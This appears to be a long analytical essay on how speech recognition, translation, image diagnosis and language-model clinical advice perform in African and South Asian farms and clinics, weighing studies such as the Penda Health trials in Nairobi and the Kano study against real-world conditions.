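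Speech models trained for the region do better than general ones, but accuracy varies widely by language. Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji (2026), in *AfriVox-v2*, tested five models on unscripted African speech, including podcasts and interviews. The best, Sahara-v2, had an average error rate of 24% over 14 languages, compared with 32% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Sahara-v2 comes from the researchers' own company, Intron Health. In Swahili the three best models had error rates below 8%, but in Fulani, a language spoken across much of West Africa, none got below 35%. The Embu farmer asked in Swahili, so she would probably do quite well with current software. The Swahili results may still understate the errors she would encounter, since all five models did better on unscripted Swahili than on people reading aloud, perhaps because they had trained on recordings similar to the unscripted ones.

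Numbers and names remained a weak point, which matters in farming because advice about a pesticide usually includes both. Sahara-v2 had an error rate of about 16% on sentences about farming, but 20% on sentences containing numbers and 23% on those containing names of people, places or things. The farming figure is only approximate because Gemini 3 assigned the topic labels, and people who checked a sample found that fewer than half were right.

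Recordings from working farms are harder to transcribe. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts*, Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi (2026) tested up to ten systems on 10,934 questions that farmers and extension workers had asked FarmerChat, an advice service. The researchers work for Digital Green, the non-profit that runs FarmerChat. They had GPT-4o compare the leading system's transcripts in each language with human transcripts and judge whether the errors would change the advice.

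| Language | Lowest word error rate | Transcripts that would lead to different advice | Transcripts with a completely different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 16.2% | 18.2% | 18.4% |
| Telugu | 33.2% | 15.1% | 11.9% |
| Odia | 35.1% | 28.3% | 21.9% |

By this measure, errors would have spoiled 37% of the Hindi questions and half of the Odia ones. The ratings are shaky, however, because nobody compared them with the judgement of human experts. Telugu also scored better than Hindi despite having twice the word error rate, perhaps partly because Telugu questions tend to be shorter.

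Later work at Digital Green found better results for Hindi. Singh and colleagues had a language model judge whether each transcript preserved the farmer's point. It found the point intact in 83% of recordings with little noise and 78% of the noisiest, and entirely lost in 6% and 10% respectively. Replacing 90% with 82% in the calculation above leaves two thirds of calls intact. These figures still depend on one machine judging another's work, but on either set of figures, 90% is too high for a noisy field in Bihar.

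### Farm words and local names

Word error rate counts every word equally, but a farmer's question may depend on just one. Singh and colleagues list the mistakes they found most often in Hindi. *Davā* (medicine or pesticide) became *dāvā* (claim) 335 times, *khād* (fertiliser) became *khādya* (food) 194 times, and *bīj* (seed) became *bīch* (in between) 153 times. A spelling checker would not flag any of these, because each wrong word is also a real one.

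Chandrashekar and colleagues also calculated a weighted error rate, in which names of crops, pests and farming practices count four times as much as ordinary words. Google's speech-to-text service made the fewest errors in Hindi overall but came fifth on the weighted measure, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the main speaker's words alone, rose from third to first. A farming service that chose its supplier by the overall ranking would have picked one that was comparatively bad at the words farmers most need it to get right.

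Digital Green tried to correct these errors with a list of about 18,000 farming terms. The software replaces a word only if farmers almost never use it and it closely resembles a single term on the list. This had very little effect. Across four speech recognition systems and more than 2,600 recordings, it changed 194 transcripts, lowering the word error rate in 37 and raising it in 17. Replacing more words would have been risky, because about three quarters of the sound-alike pairs the team examined were words with different meanings. Only by using the rest of the sentence can one tell whether a farmer said "pesticide" or "claim". People do this without thinking, and a language model might do it too if the doubtful words were marked. The team has designed such a step but has not yet measured its effect.

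Software also fails on words that are missing from dictionaries. Bengali farmers use the word *magra* for the pest listed in manuals as "stem borer", according to *Cost-Efficient Cross-Lingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), so a search of the manuals for *magra* finds nothing. *Unlocking AI's Potential in Agriculture* (2026) describes the same problem with fall armyworm, a caterpillar that attacks maize and has different names in different regions. A model trained on reports from one region may fail to recognise the same pest in reports from another.

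This is the kind of knowledge Hayek described, which anybody in the village could supply but nobody had recorded. *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services* (Babu and Ramadugo, 2026) reports that staff of Farm Vaidya, an Indian company that makes a telephone adviser for Telugu speakers, went from village to village recording conversations and collected more than 5,000 local terms that no dataset contained. Once a name has been collected, a system can easily use it. The Bengali system looks up the farmer's word in a table and adds the scientific term to the search. The name of a pest, unlike the price of tin, will probably be the same next year. Babu and Ramadugo, one of whom runs Farm Vaidya, give no figures for how much the new terms improved its advice.

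Local words can also disappear when people prepare the training data. Transcribers tend to write the word they know the speaker meant. When Digital Green asked them to write what the farmer had said, with the standard form beside it in braces, they added a standard form in 183 of 825 recordings. With only one box to fill in, many would presumably have entered the standard word and left the farmer's version out of the record, a small example of what Scott called legibility.

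Some projects deliberately simplify the language. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026), which introduces a public test for a language of Mali, notes that people who collect African speech often work under strict rules against slang, background noise and switching between languages. Its own test represents an "equally 'pure' version" of Bambara. This makes scores easier to compare, but a model that scores well could still perform badly on speech in a Bamako market.

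### Translating the answer

The farmer hears only the translated answer, so translation from English matters as much as translation into it. Here too, quality can differ greatly between languages. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, had people rate translations from English into two West African languages on a five-point scale. The systems scored between 4.0 and 4.5 in Hausa, which is good enough to use, but only between 1.0 and 2.2 in Fongbe, which is too poor to use. GPT-4o did best in Hausa and Gemini did best in Fongbe.

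*Kissan-Dost* (2026), which describes a Pakistani project that lets farmers ask about readings from sensors in their fields, reports an even larger gap between languages. It gives the open model Llama 3.3 a translation score of 0.81 for Urdu, close to the best, and zero for Punjabi. Urdu is the national language, but 73% of people in rural Punjab speak Punjabi. A team that tested its service only in Urdu would not have discovered the problem until it launched in the villages. These scores came from software, and Adjovi and colleagues warn that one popular automatic measure can hardly distinguish good translations from bad in Hausa and Fongbe. A difference of a few hundredths may therefore mean little, though it would be hard to attribute a score of zero to flaws in the measure.

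### What new recordings have fixed

If scarce data were the main cause of poor speech recognition, recording more speech should fix it. Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026) tested this in *WaxalNet* on 19 African languages, using recordings of people describing pictures in their own words. Without extra training, the best model that covered all 19 languages had an average error rate of 52.3%. After training on recordings from the same collection, a smaller model reached 31.5%.

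The benefit varied widely. In Luganda, the main language of central Uganda, the error rate fell from 32% to 11%, and in Wolaytta, an Ethiopian language, from 85% to 37%. There was no improvement in Lingala, because an existing model already did as well as the newly trained ones. In Ikposo, spoken in Togo, the rate fell only from 84% to 69%, which is still too high to be useful. Training on the other 18 languages did not make up for a lack of recordings in the language itself. These results are strong evidence for the scarcity explanation, though the Ikposo result suggests that scarcity may not account for everything.

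The improvement did not carry over when Olufemi and colleagues tested their models on people reading sentences aloud. The Luganda model that got 11% of words wrong on picture descriptions got 51% wrong on the read sentences, up from 44% before the extra training. Because of this distribution shift within one language, a developer who wants a model to understand farmers on the telephone needs recordings of such calls. For a similar reason, IFPRI, the International Food Policy Research Institute, worked with Farm Radio International to train a model on Luganda radio speech, and reports a 10% improvement over existing models.

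Greater accuracy also takes more computing power. On a single processor thread, the best model in the WaxalNet study took four to five times the length of a recording to process it. A lighter version ran about four times faster than real time. Its error rate was 3.5 percentage points higher, but many services would reasonably prefer it.

Some speech recognition errors on farms have little to do with language data. About one FarmerChat recording in five contains more than one voice. In one, a helper holding the phone asks, "brother, which question are you going to ask", and the farmer then says that pests are attacking his mustard. Ordinary speech recognition merges their words. Singh and colleagues trained a small model to separate the speakers and kept the loudest one who spoke for a reasonable time, assuming that the farmer is usually nearest the phone. With a few minor additions, this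 cut the word error rate on recordings with several speakers by 32% to 42% for three commercial systems and by 16% for one that runs on a phone. On the noisiest recordings, removing background noise helped one of the four systems and made two worse.

Better transcripts did not always produce better advice. In a small pilot, the team passed cleaned and uncleaned versions of very noisy recordings through the whole service. A language model judge showed no preference for the answers based on the cleaned recordings. On the hardest recordings, both transcripts were wrong in different ways.

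### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Photographs avoid the problem of words but have other problems. The best-known case involves a model that Google researchers trained to detect diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs from the United States and India. The disease damages the retina and can blind people with diabetes if it isn't treated in time. Thailand had few specialists to read such photographs, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for a result that the model could give in minutes.

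Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, watched nurses use the system in 11 Thai clinics in 2018 and 2019. In the first six months, it rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Its designers had made it reject doubtful photographs so that it would not miss disease, but they had trained it on better photographs than the clinics could produce. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, and slow internet delayed the results.

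*AI in the "Real World"* (Okolo, 2020) describes how this affected nurses and patients. Nurses who already had too many patients had to take more photographs of each one, so visits became longer. Patients whom the system referred, rightly or wrongly, had to take more time off work and travel to a clinic further away. Okolo argues that the developers should have studied the clinics' routines before installing the system, since the nurses could have told them about most of these problems. Anyone who works in a clinic knows which rooms are dark, for example, even though nobody records it.

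When the system rejects a photograph, the nurse learns at once that something is wrong, whereas a farmer does not learn that "fertiliser" has been rendered as "food". When the photographs were good enough, the model worked well on Thai patients. Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, followed more than 7,600 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected 91% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 85% for the retina specialists who checked its results, and the two had nearly identical rates of false alarms. So there is little sign that Thai eyes differed from the training data in ways that affected the model's accuracy. The programme still placed a burden on clinics, though, because it referred almost a third of the patients for disease, poor eyesight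 or unreadable photographs.

### Leaf photographs

In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) trained a model on 54,306 photographs of healthy and diseased leaves from 14 crops. It correctly identified the crop and disease in 99.35% of unseen photographs from the same collection, which showed single leaves against a plain background. On photographs from other sources, accuracy fell to about 31%. This was well above the under 3% expected from random guessing among the 38 categories, but too low for a farmer to rely on.

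Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering Bias in the PlantVillage Dataset*, found part of the reason. He trained a model on only eight background pixels from each photograph, and it still chose the right category 49% of the time. The photographers had evidently worked through the diseases in batches, with slightly different light or backing for each, and a model could use those differences without learning much about plants. Adding more photographs taken in the same way would not have made the score more meaningful.

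Field photographs are better training data, but a model trained on them can still do worse in use than in testing. In *A Mobile-Based Deep Learning Model for Cassava Disease Diagnosis* (2019), Ramcharan, McCloskey and colleagues built a phone app to diagnose disease in cassava, a root crop that feeds much of Africa, and tried it in a Tanzanian field. Even on leaves with pronounced symptoms, its score on a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms was 32% worse than in the original test, mainly because it missed more diseased leaves.

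Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model*, tested a later version, PlantVillage Nuru, which works without an internet connection. It identified cassava diseases and mite damage correctly 65% of the time, compared with 40% to 58% for extension officers and 18% to 31% for farmers. This result is far more useful than the 99% from 2016, because it comes from realistic conditions and is more accurate than the advice most farmers could otherwise get. The farmers' low score does not fully measure their skill, because matching a symptom to the scientists' label is different from noticing that a plant is sick and deciding whether to pull it up.

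When users photographed six leaves on each plant instead of one, the app's accuracy rose to between 74% and 88%, without any new training data.

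## Clinical advice in written tests and in working clinics

In a clinic, a language model usually works from what a nurse or health worker has written about a patient. Researchers have tested such models on invented cases, on clinics' past records and in live consultations. In written tests, the models beat local clinicians by a wide margin. Their benefit became smaller and harder to detect as the tests came closer to real patient care.

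### Written cases from Rwanda and Kenya

Front-line staff supplied the cases for two vignette studies. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) used cases from 101 community health workers in Rwanda, who treat common illnesses with little formal training and refer other patients to a health centre. The workers described typical patients in voice recordings in Kinyarwanda, the national language, and ended each with a question for a clinician. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used 7,606 written cases from 145 nurses in three Kenyan counties.

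Five language models and local clinicians then answered the questions. In Rwanda, the clinicians were 14 general practitioners and six senior nurses. In Kenya, they were 51 doctors, more than half in their first year of work, since junior doctors often supervise nurses in the country's public clinics. In each country, six more experienced physicians rated a sample of the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. They rated answers to 524 questions in Rwanda and 507 in Kenya. The researchers dropped 18 of the Rwandan questions because the raters could not agree.

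The models clearly outscored the clinicians in both countries. On the Rwandan questions in English, Google's Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56 and OpenAI's GPT-4o 4.53, while general practitioners scored 0.83 points lower than Gemini on average.

| Kenyan study | Doctors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25 to 4.72 |
| No critical information left out | 2.58 | 4.16 to 4.68 |
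| Little harm if the advice is wrong | 3.16 | 4.29 to 4.68 |
| Fit with local culture and resources | 4.33 | 4.86 for the best |
| No unnecessary information | 4.28 | 4.25 to 4.35 |
| Median length in words | 100 | 377 to 1,015 |

The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored higher than the doctors even on local fit (fourth row), where models might be expected to lack knowledge. The doctors were closer to o3 there than on guidelines, where they were almost two points behind. In Rwanda, every model also beat the clinicians on all 11 criteria, including local context.

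The models given the Kenyan vignettes were instructed to answer as a professor of primary health care in Kenya and to follow local guidelines where appropriate. This helped them draw on whatever their training text contained about Kenyan medicine. But neither the instructions nor the vignettes described a particular clinic. A physician rating an answer could therefore judge whether it suited a typical Kenyan clinic, but not whether it suited one that had just run out of amoxicillin.

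After the switch to Kinyarwanda, four of the models scored only 0.15 points lower on average and still outscored the clinicians. The fifth, an open medical model called Meditron-70B, produced nothing usable. Linguists had corrected every transcript before the models received it, which helps explain why the drop was so small when farmers' speech had produced such high error rates. The result shows that the four models could read Kinyarwanda, but not how well a spoken service would do.

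### Missing details and long answers

Before anyone answered the Rwandan questions, six nurses reviewed all 7,143 and rejected 1,534, or 21%. They rejected cases that did not follow the prescribed format, had incomplete or inaudible recordings, or gave too little information for a sound answer. They did not record their reasons, so nobody knows how many cases they rejected for giving too little information. Clinicians in the Kenyan study also screened out incomplete cases.

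Excluding unanswerable questions makes sense in an exam, because answers to them can't be graded fairly. But it also removes many of the cases that would show whether models fail because they lack unrecorded knowledge. A village health worker still sees patients whose histories are incomplete, and can ask when the fever started or look at the child's breathing. A model would have to detect that information was missing and request it.

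Models have been poor at recognising when they have too little information to decide. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026), which argues against letting models assess patients unsupervised, describes a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the testers cut the patient's history to a fifth of the full account, the share of cases in which a model recognised that it could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. The paper also cites a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public. Three models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given complete descriptions, but in fewer than 34.5% when people described the problem to the model themselves. People who used a model did no better than a control group without one.

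Several of the critics work for a medical AI company, Atman Labs, and the models in the randomised study are now old. The results suggest that models have a general weakness in handling patients' incomplete accounts, not one specific to poor countries. This weakness may do more harm where no physician is available to take a proper history.

The models may also have scored higher because their answers were longer, since longer answers tend to leave out less and several of the criteria reward completeness. In Rwanda, the general practitioners scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but only 3.38 for including what was important, and Rutunda and colleagues thought that the raters preferred the models' longer, structured answers. The Kenyan doctors wrote by hand and were told to answer as if advising a nurse, so they could reasonably skip things any nurse knows. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge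 that the two tasks were not equivalent, and that raters may have guessed which answers came from a model even though nobody told them.

The raters also often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, pairs of Kenyan raters scored between −0.10 and 0.55, depending on the criterion and who wrote the answer. Software cannot yet replace human raters. *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that the best AI judge of the Rwandan answers matched human raters on only four of the 11 criteria.

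Answer length probably does not explain the whole gap. A short answer can still address a question well, but the Kenyan doctors scored 2.99 for understanding and addressing the question, while every model scored at least 4.32. Mwaniki and colleagues also excluded 231 poor or incomplete answers by clinicians, which must have raised the doctors' average. On a well-described case, the models very likely had more medical knowledge than the people a Kenyan nurse would normally consult.

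### Records from Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, a private company with social aims, runs 16 outpatient clinics in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu County. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who is not a physician but can diagnose and prescribe after a three-year diploma. In February 2024 Penda added a button to its electronic medical records that let clinicians send their notes, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o and get advice back.

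In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had used the button. The reviewers compared the clinician's first note, the model's advice and the final note. They had safety concerns about 37% of the first notes, most often because the clinician had chosen an unsuitable drug or had not considered a serious alternative diagnosis. Without the tool, patients at this fairly well-run chain of clinics would have received the care described in the first notes.

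The model's advice agreed entirely or mostly with Kenyan guidelines in 99% of cases, but 7.8% of the responses (115) contained a recommendation that the reviewers considered harmful, and they rated 37 of these as major concerns. Both figures can be true because each response covered several matters and could include one bad suggestion among good ones. The model was commenting on a history and an examination that the clinicians had already carried out, so the difference between their 37% and its 7.8% does not show that it was almost five times safer than they were.

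Two of its mistakes show that it lacked local knowledge. It flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal in Nairobi, which is at about 1,800 metres, where the air is thinner. It also read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision", when the clinician meant "fair general condition".

Any clinician in Nairobi would have avoided these mistakes, but neither fact is hard to put into words. Textbooks describe how altitude affects oxygen levels, and the model's instructions could include where the clinics are. A short glossary would explain the abbreviations, much as a table of local pest names helped the Bengali farming service. The mistakes are a reason to ask staff what an outsider would misread, but they aren't evidence that the knowledge is tacit.

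It is harder to tell how often a lack of local knowledge caused harm. Agweyu and colleagues write that inappropriate advice was often poorly suited to Kenyan primary care, for example because it called for a test the clinics did not offer. Yet the reviewers classed only three of the 115 harmful responses as culturally or contextually inappropriate. In 78% of the records they found no constraint the model should have taken into account, and in nearly all the rest they thought it had adapted fully. The reviewers had only the records, so they may have missed some problems, because a clinician who knows that a patient can't afford a drug will often prescribe another without writing down why.

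Most worryingly, the clinicians adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%) at least in part, but removed or reduced the danger in only 22% of the first notes that had raised a safety concern. The model had usually given helpful advice about those concerns.

Inertia could explain much of the difference between 58% and 22%, even though it looks as though clinicians preferred bad advice to good. In 62% of consultations, they changed nothing after reading the advice. Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the major concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's note. Clinicians could "adopt" such advice by leaving the note alone, but to act on good advice they had to reopen a decision with the next patient waiting.

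Either way, clinicians were a weak safeguard, because they stopped fewer than half of the harmful recommendations. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result. Some ratings were also debatable, and one reviewer raised ten of the 37 major concerns.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda then rebuilt the tool so that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. The new version checked the notes whenever a clinician finished a section and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to read and acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but could still overrule it.

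Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that much of this work consisted of fitting the tool to the clinics. An early design checked the notes when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it. The model's standards also required more detailed histories than Penda's staff normally wrote, so the developers relaxed them. They added a summary of Kenyan guidelines to the model's instructions and stopped it from recommending tests that the clinics could not do. These changes required developers to watch clinicians at work, as Okolo thought the designers of the Thai eye-screening system should have done, but did not require a new model.

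From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered almost 40,000 visits. A group of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors and 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history than clinicians without it.

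Coaching contributed a good deal to the tool's effect. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved nearly as often as their colleagues would have if they had been able to see them. Penda then appointed enthusiastic clinicians as coaches and told each user how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. Clinicians also began to trigger fewer red alerts, so they may have been learning from the tool.

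However, the physicians rated notes, and the tool prompts people to write better notes. If a clinician asked about allergies but recorded the answer only after an alert, the rating would improve while the care stayed the same. The especially large drop in history errors could reflect better notes or a real improvement in care. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* warned that unusually high initial error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the gains. The published figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

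The patients' own reports gave weaker evidence of benefit. When Penda telephoned eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and more than 60% of patients did not respond to the calls. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

### The trial with 9,691 patients

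A stricter test of patients' health came almost immediately, and it lost far fewer patients to follow-up. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research staff telephoned the patients after three and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, meaning that within 14 days a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. A panel of family physicians decided which cases counted as failures, without knowing who had used the tool.

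Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%), which gives a raw odds ratio of about 1.08. The main result, however, was an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77. A ratio below 1 means that failure was less likely with the tool, so the raw and adjusted ratios point in opposite directions.

The reversal is possible because the two groups were spread differently across clinics, and clinics differ in how sick their patients are. At the Zimmerman clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 of the patients and those without it saw 401, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. The invented figures below show how such a split can reverse a result.

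| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at a clinic with sicker patients | 16 of 400 (4%) | 33 of 1,100 (3%) |
| Failures at a clinic with healthier patients | 11 of 1,100 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Failures at both clinics together | 27 of 1,500 (1.8%) | 36 of 1,500 (2.4%) |

In this example the tool prevents a quarter of the failures at each clinic, but it looks harmful overall because most of the patients who had it were at the clinic where failures are common. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion. The trial's main analysis makes a similar adjustment across all 16 clinics and also adjusts for differences between clinicians, so the adjusted ratio is a better guide than the raw rates.

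The estimate is still uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Only 196 failures occurred across 16 clinics and 103 clinicians, so the estimate depends rather heavily on the statistical model. The separate estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

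Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. A benefit that large now looks unlikely, but a small one remains quite possible. There was little room for improvement over 14 days because 98% of patients recovered without a treatment failure. The benefits of better treatment for high blood pressure would take years to appear, though the trial also found no increase in diagnoses of it. The panel attributed none of the six deaths and 27 hospital admissions to the tool, but a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in events this rare.

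Again, the notes improved more clearly than the patients' health. In 2,000 consultations the panel reviewed, clinicians with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis and for treatment plan. They prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients about as often as colleagues without it, but spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost four cents.

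### What clinicians did with 1,000 alerts

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged their response justified in only 284 cases.

On these figures, the main problem was that clinicians did not act on enough of the good advice they received. Kenyan family physicians with at least ten years' experience approved of most of the model's recommendations, which counts against the idea that it failed for lack of local knowledge. A better model will not help much when clinicians do not follow good advice, but coaching or a quieter waiting room might.

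However, the panel may have judged the clinicians too harshly. It saw only the records, and a clinician may have ignored an alert for a reason that was not written down, such as that the patient had already tried the drug or could not pay for the test. Nobody can tell from the record alone whether a clinician had a good reason or was rushing.

At its best, the tool prompted clinicians to gather new information. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, took a four-month-old boy's fever and stuffy nose for a cold. A yellow alert flagged his high heart rate and advised her to check his heart. She heard a whooshing sound that could indicate a heart defect and sent him to a specialist. The model could use his recorded heart rate and general medical knowledge, but only someone with a stethoscope could hear the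 murmur. One case doesn't show how often this happens.

### Physicians who examined the same patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) directly addressed the problem of judging care from notes, in a study of 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each patient saw a community health extension worker, who has a three-year diploma, and then a physician. The health worker examined the patient, wrote a plan, and revised it after receiving comments from a language model. The physician independently examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the health worker's two plans without knowing which was which. This comparison covered only 491 patients because a software error had spoiled the random ordering of the plans for the earlier ones.

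With the tool, the health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients and diagnoses for 41%, and after 95% of consultations they said it had helped them provide better care. The physicians saw little difference between the original and revised plans. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions reduced that share by less than one percentage point. The share of plans that left out a needed drug fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but useless tests rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

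Academic physicians who had never met the patients judged the revised plans much more favourably than the on-site physicians did. Both groups rated the same 59 cases, which the researchers had picked mostly because the on-site physicians saw serious harm or a large difference between the plans. According to the academics, revision cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The on-site physicians put the reduction at about four points, which could have been due to chance.

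Much of the disagreement seems to have concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model had recommended more care. The academics, who had more training, may have understood the long-term risks better, or the on-site physicians, who had talked to the patients, may have doubted that the patients would keep up a more demanding treatment. Abaluck and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. If the second is, the on-site physicians had important local knowledge that a reader could not get from the notes.

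Laboratory tests provided an objective check. Only 2.6% of the patients tested for malaria had it, but the health workers had wanted to test 54% of them. After the model's comments this fell to 50%, still twice the physicians' rate. The drop was an improvement, since malaria was uncommon locally. For urinary infections and anaemia, however, the model led health workers to order more tests without finding significantly more cases. The physicians also missed most cases of anaemia, so their judgement was an imperfect standard.

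The researchers also ran something close to the practical test for missing knowledge, by giving the model the symptoms the physician had recorded instead of the health worker's. The model's advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. Incomplete histories were therefore part of the problem, but probably not most of it. The rest might come from what a physician notices but does not write down, or from ordinary differences between the model's advice and a doctor's on how to treat the same facts.

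Health workers did not make up for the model's weaknesses. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Those on tests and drugs were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and they chose the helpful ones only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Unlike the Penda figures, this result can't be mainly due to clinicians leaving their notes unchanged, because these recommendations would have changed the plan.

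### From city clinics to rural posts

None of these live studies took place at a remote health post. Penda's clinics have on-site pharmacies and laboratories, and regular training and audits. Before it used any language model, Penda had built rule-based reminders into its records. Together with other improvements, these raised adherence to guidelines from the national figure of about 40% to more than 90% within a year. The Kano clinics had a laboratory, and physicians were available in person or by video link.

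Staff at a rural post may make more mistakes, which would give a model more to correct. Agweyu and colleagues suggest for this reason that the tool might do more good in poorer settings than it did at Penda. But problems of supply can limit the value of its advice. A recommendation to test for anaemia is useless where there is no test, and advice to refer a patient may be useless if the minibus fare to the nearest hospital is a day's wages.

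In the review of Penda's records, physicians had safety concerns about 14% of the consultations with high-quality notes and 63% of those with totally inadequate notes. So the staff who most need advice tend to give a model the least information. Many rural posts keep only a paper register, which a tool that reads electronic records could not use.

Evidence from outside the cities is only starting to arrive. Whitehead (2026), in *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers*, reports on a system for tracking illnesses with fever in four Ugandan districts. Its assessments largely agreed with those of Village Health Teams, the country's community health workers. This is an encouraging sign that the system is not wildly wrong, but it doesn't show that the system improves on the workers' judgement, since the two also agree when both miss the same illness. Finding out which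 assessments are right requires testing the patients or following them up.

A study in two Rwandan districts, Nyabihu and Musanze, should come closer to rural practice than any of the others. Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, planned to record 800 consultations between community health workers and patients. Software would transcribe each conversation and translate it into English, and GPT-4 would decide whether to refer the patient. The transcripts would reflect the hesitations, partial answers and missed questions that written vignettes leave out. They would still omit whatever the health worker saw or felt, and the panel of doctors judging the decisions would lack that information too, because they would use the same transcripts.

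Menon and colleagues therefore planned a second comparison that also used what happened to each patient over the next 14 days and, for those referred, what the health centre found. Recruitment began in July 2025 and results were due later that year, but none seem to have been published by the start of December 2026.

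## Farm advice and the conditions of a particular farm

Whether a farmer with poor soil should buy fertiliser also depends on her savings, the rain and the price of maize at harvest, whereas a patient with malaria needs much the same drug whether she is rich or poor. Some of the facts that bear on the farmer's decision are in databases, she could supply others if asked, and nobody can know the rest until the season is over.

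### What a correct answer depends on

The same input can have very different effects on two farms. Agricultural lime, for example, makes acid soil less acid. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) reports that lime raised maize yields in Kenyan trials by 5% to 75%, depending on the area, the soil and the amount applied. Soil is only one of the things a good adviser would consider. The table lists the main ones for a farmer who asks what to put on her maize.

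| Condition | How a service could find out | What it would probably still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Soil | A soil map, a laboratory test or a sensor in the field | Differences within the plot, such as a corner that floods |
| Variety | The farmer, if the service asks | The name, if she saved the seed or got it from a neighbour |
| Sowing date | The farmer | Very little |
| Pests present | Her description or a photograph | Pests she has not noticed yet |
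| Permitted products | The regulator's current list | Whether the nearest shop stocks them |
| Prices | A market price service, where one exists | The price at harvest, which nobody knows at planting |
| Cash and credit | The farmer, if she is willing to say | School fees or a funeral next month |
| Labour | The farmer | Whether relatives will come home in time to weed |
| Tolerance of loss | Questions about savings and other income | How much risk she would accept, which she may find hard to put into words |

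Existing services mostly look up a farm's physical conditions. The five prototypes that Collis and colleagues describe could request weather forecasts, soil maps for Kenya and, in some places, market prices. None of these sources covers the conditions in the last three rows of the table.

Sensors can make advice much more specific. The Pakistani project *Kissan-Dost* sent one cotton grower a message that his soil moisture had dropped to 30%, that no rain was likely for five days, and that he should water by the following evening. Farmers who received sensor readings on a dashboard had largely stopped looking at it by the second week, but they used the chatbot nearly every day. Each phase lasted only 15 days, so novelty may explain some of their interest in the chatbot.

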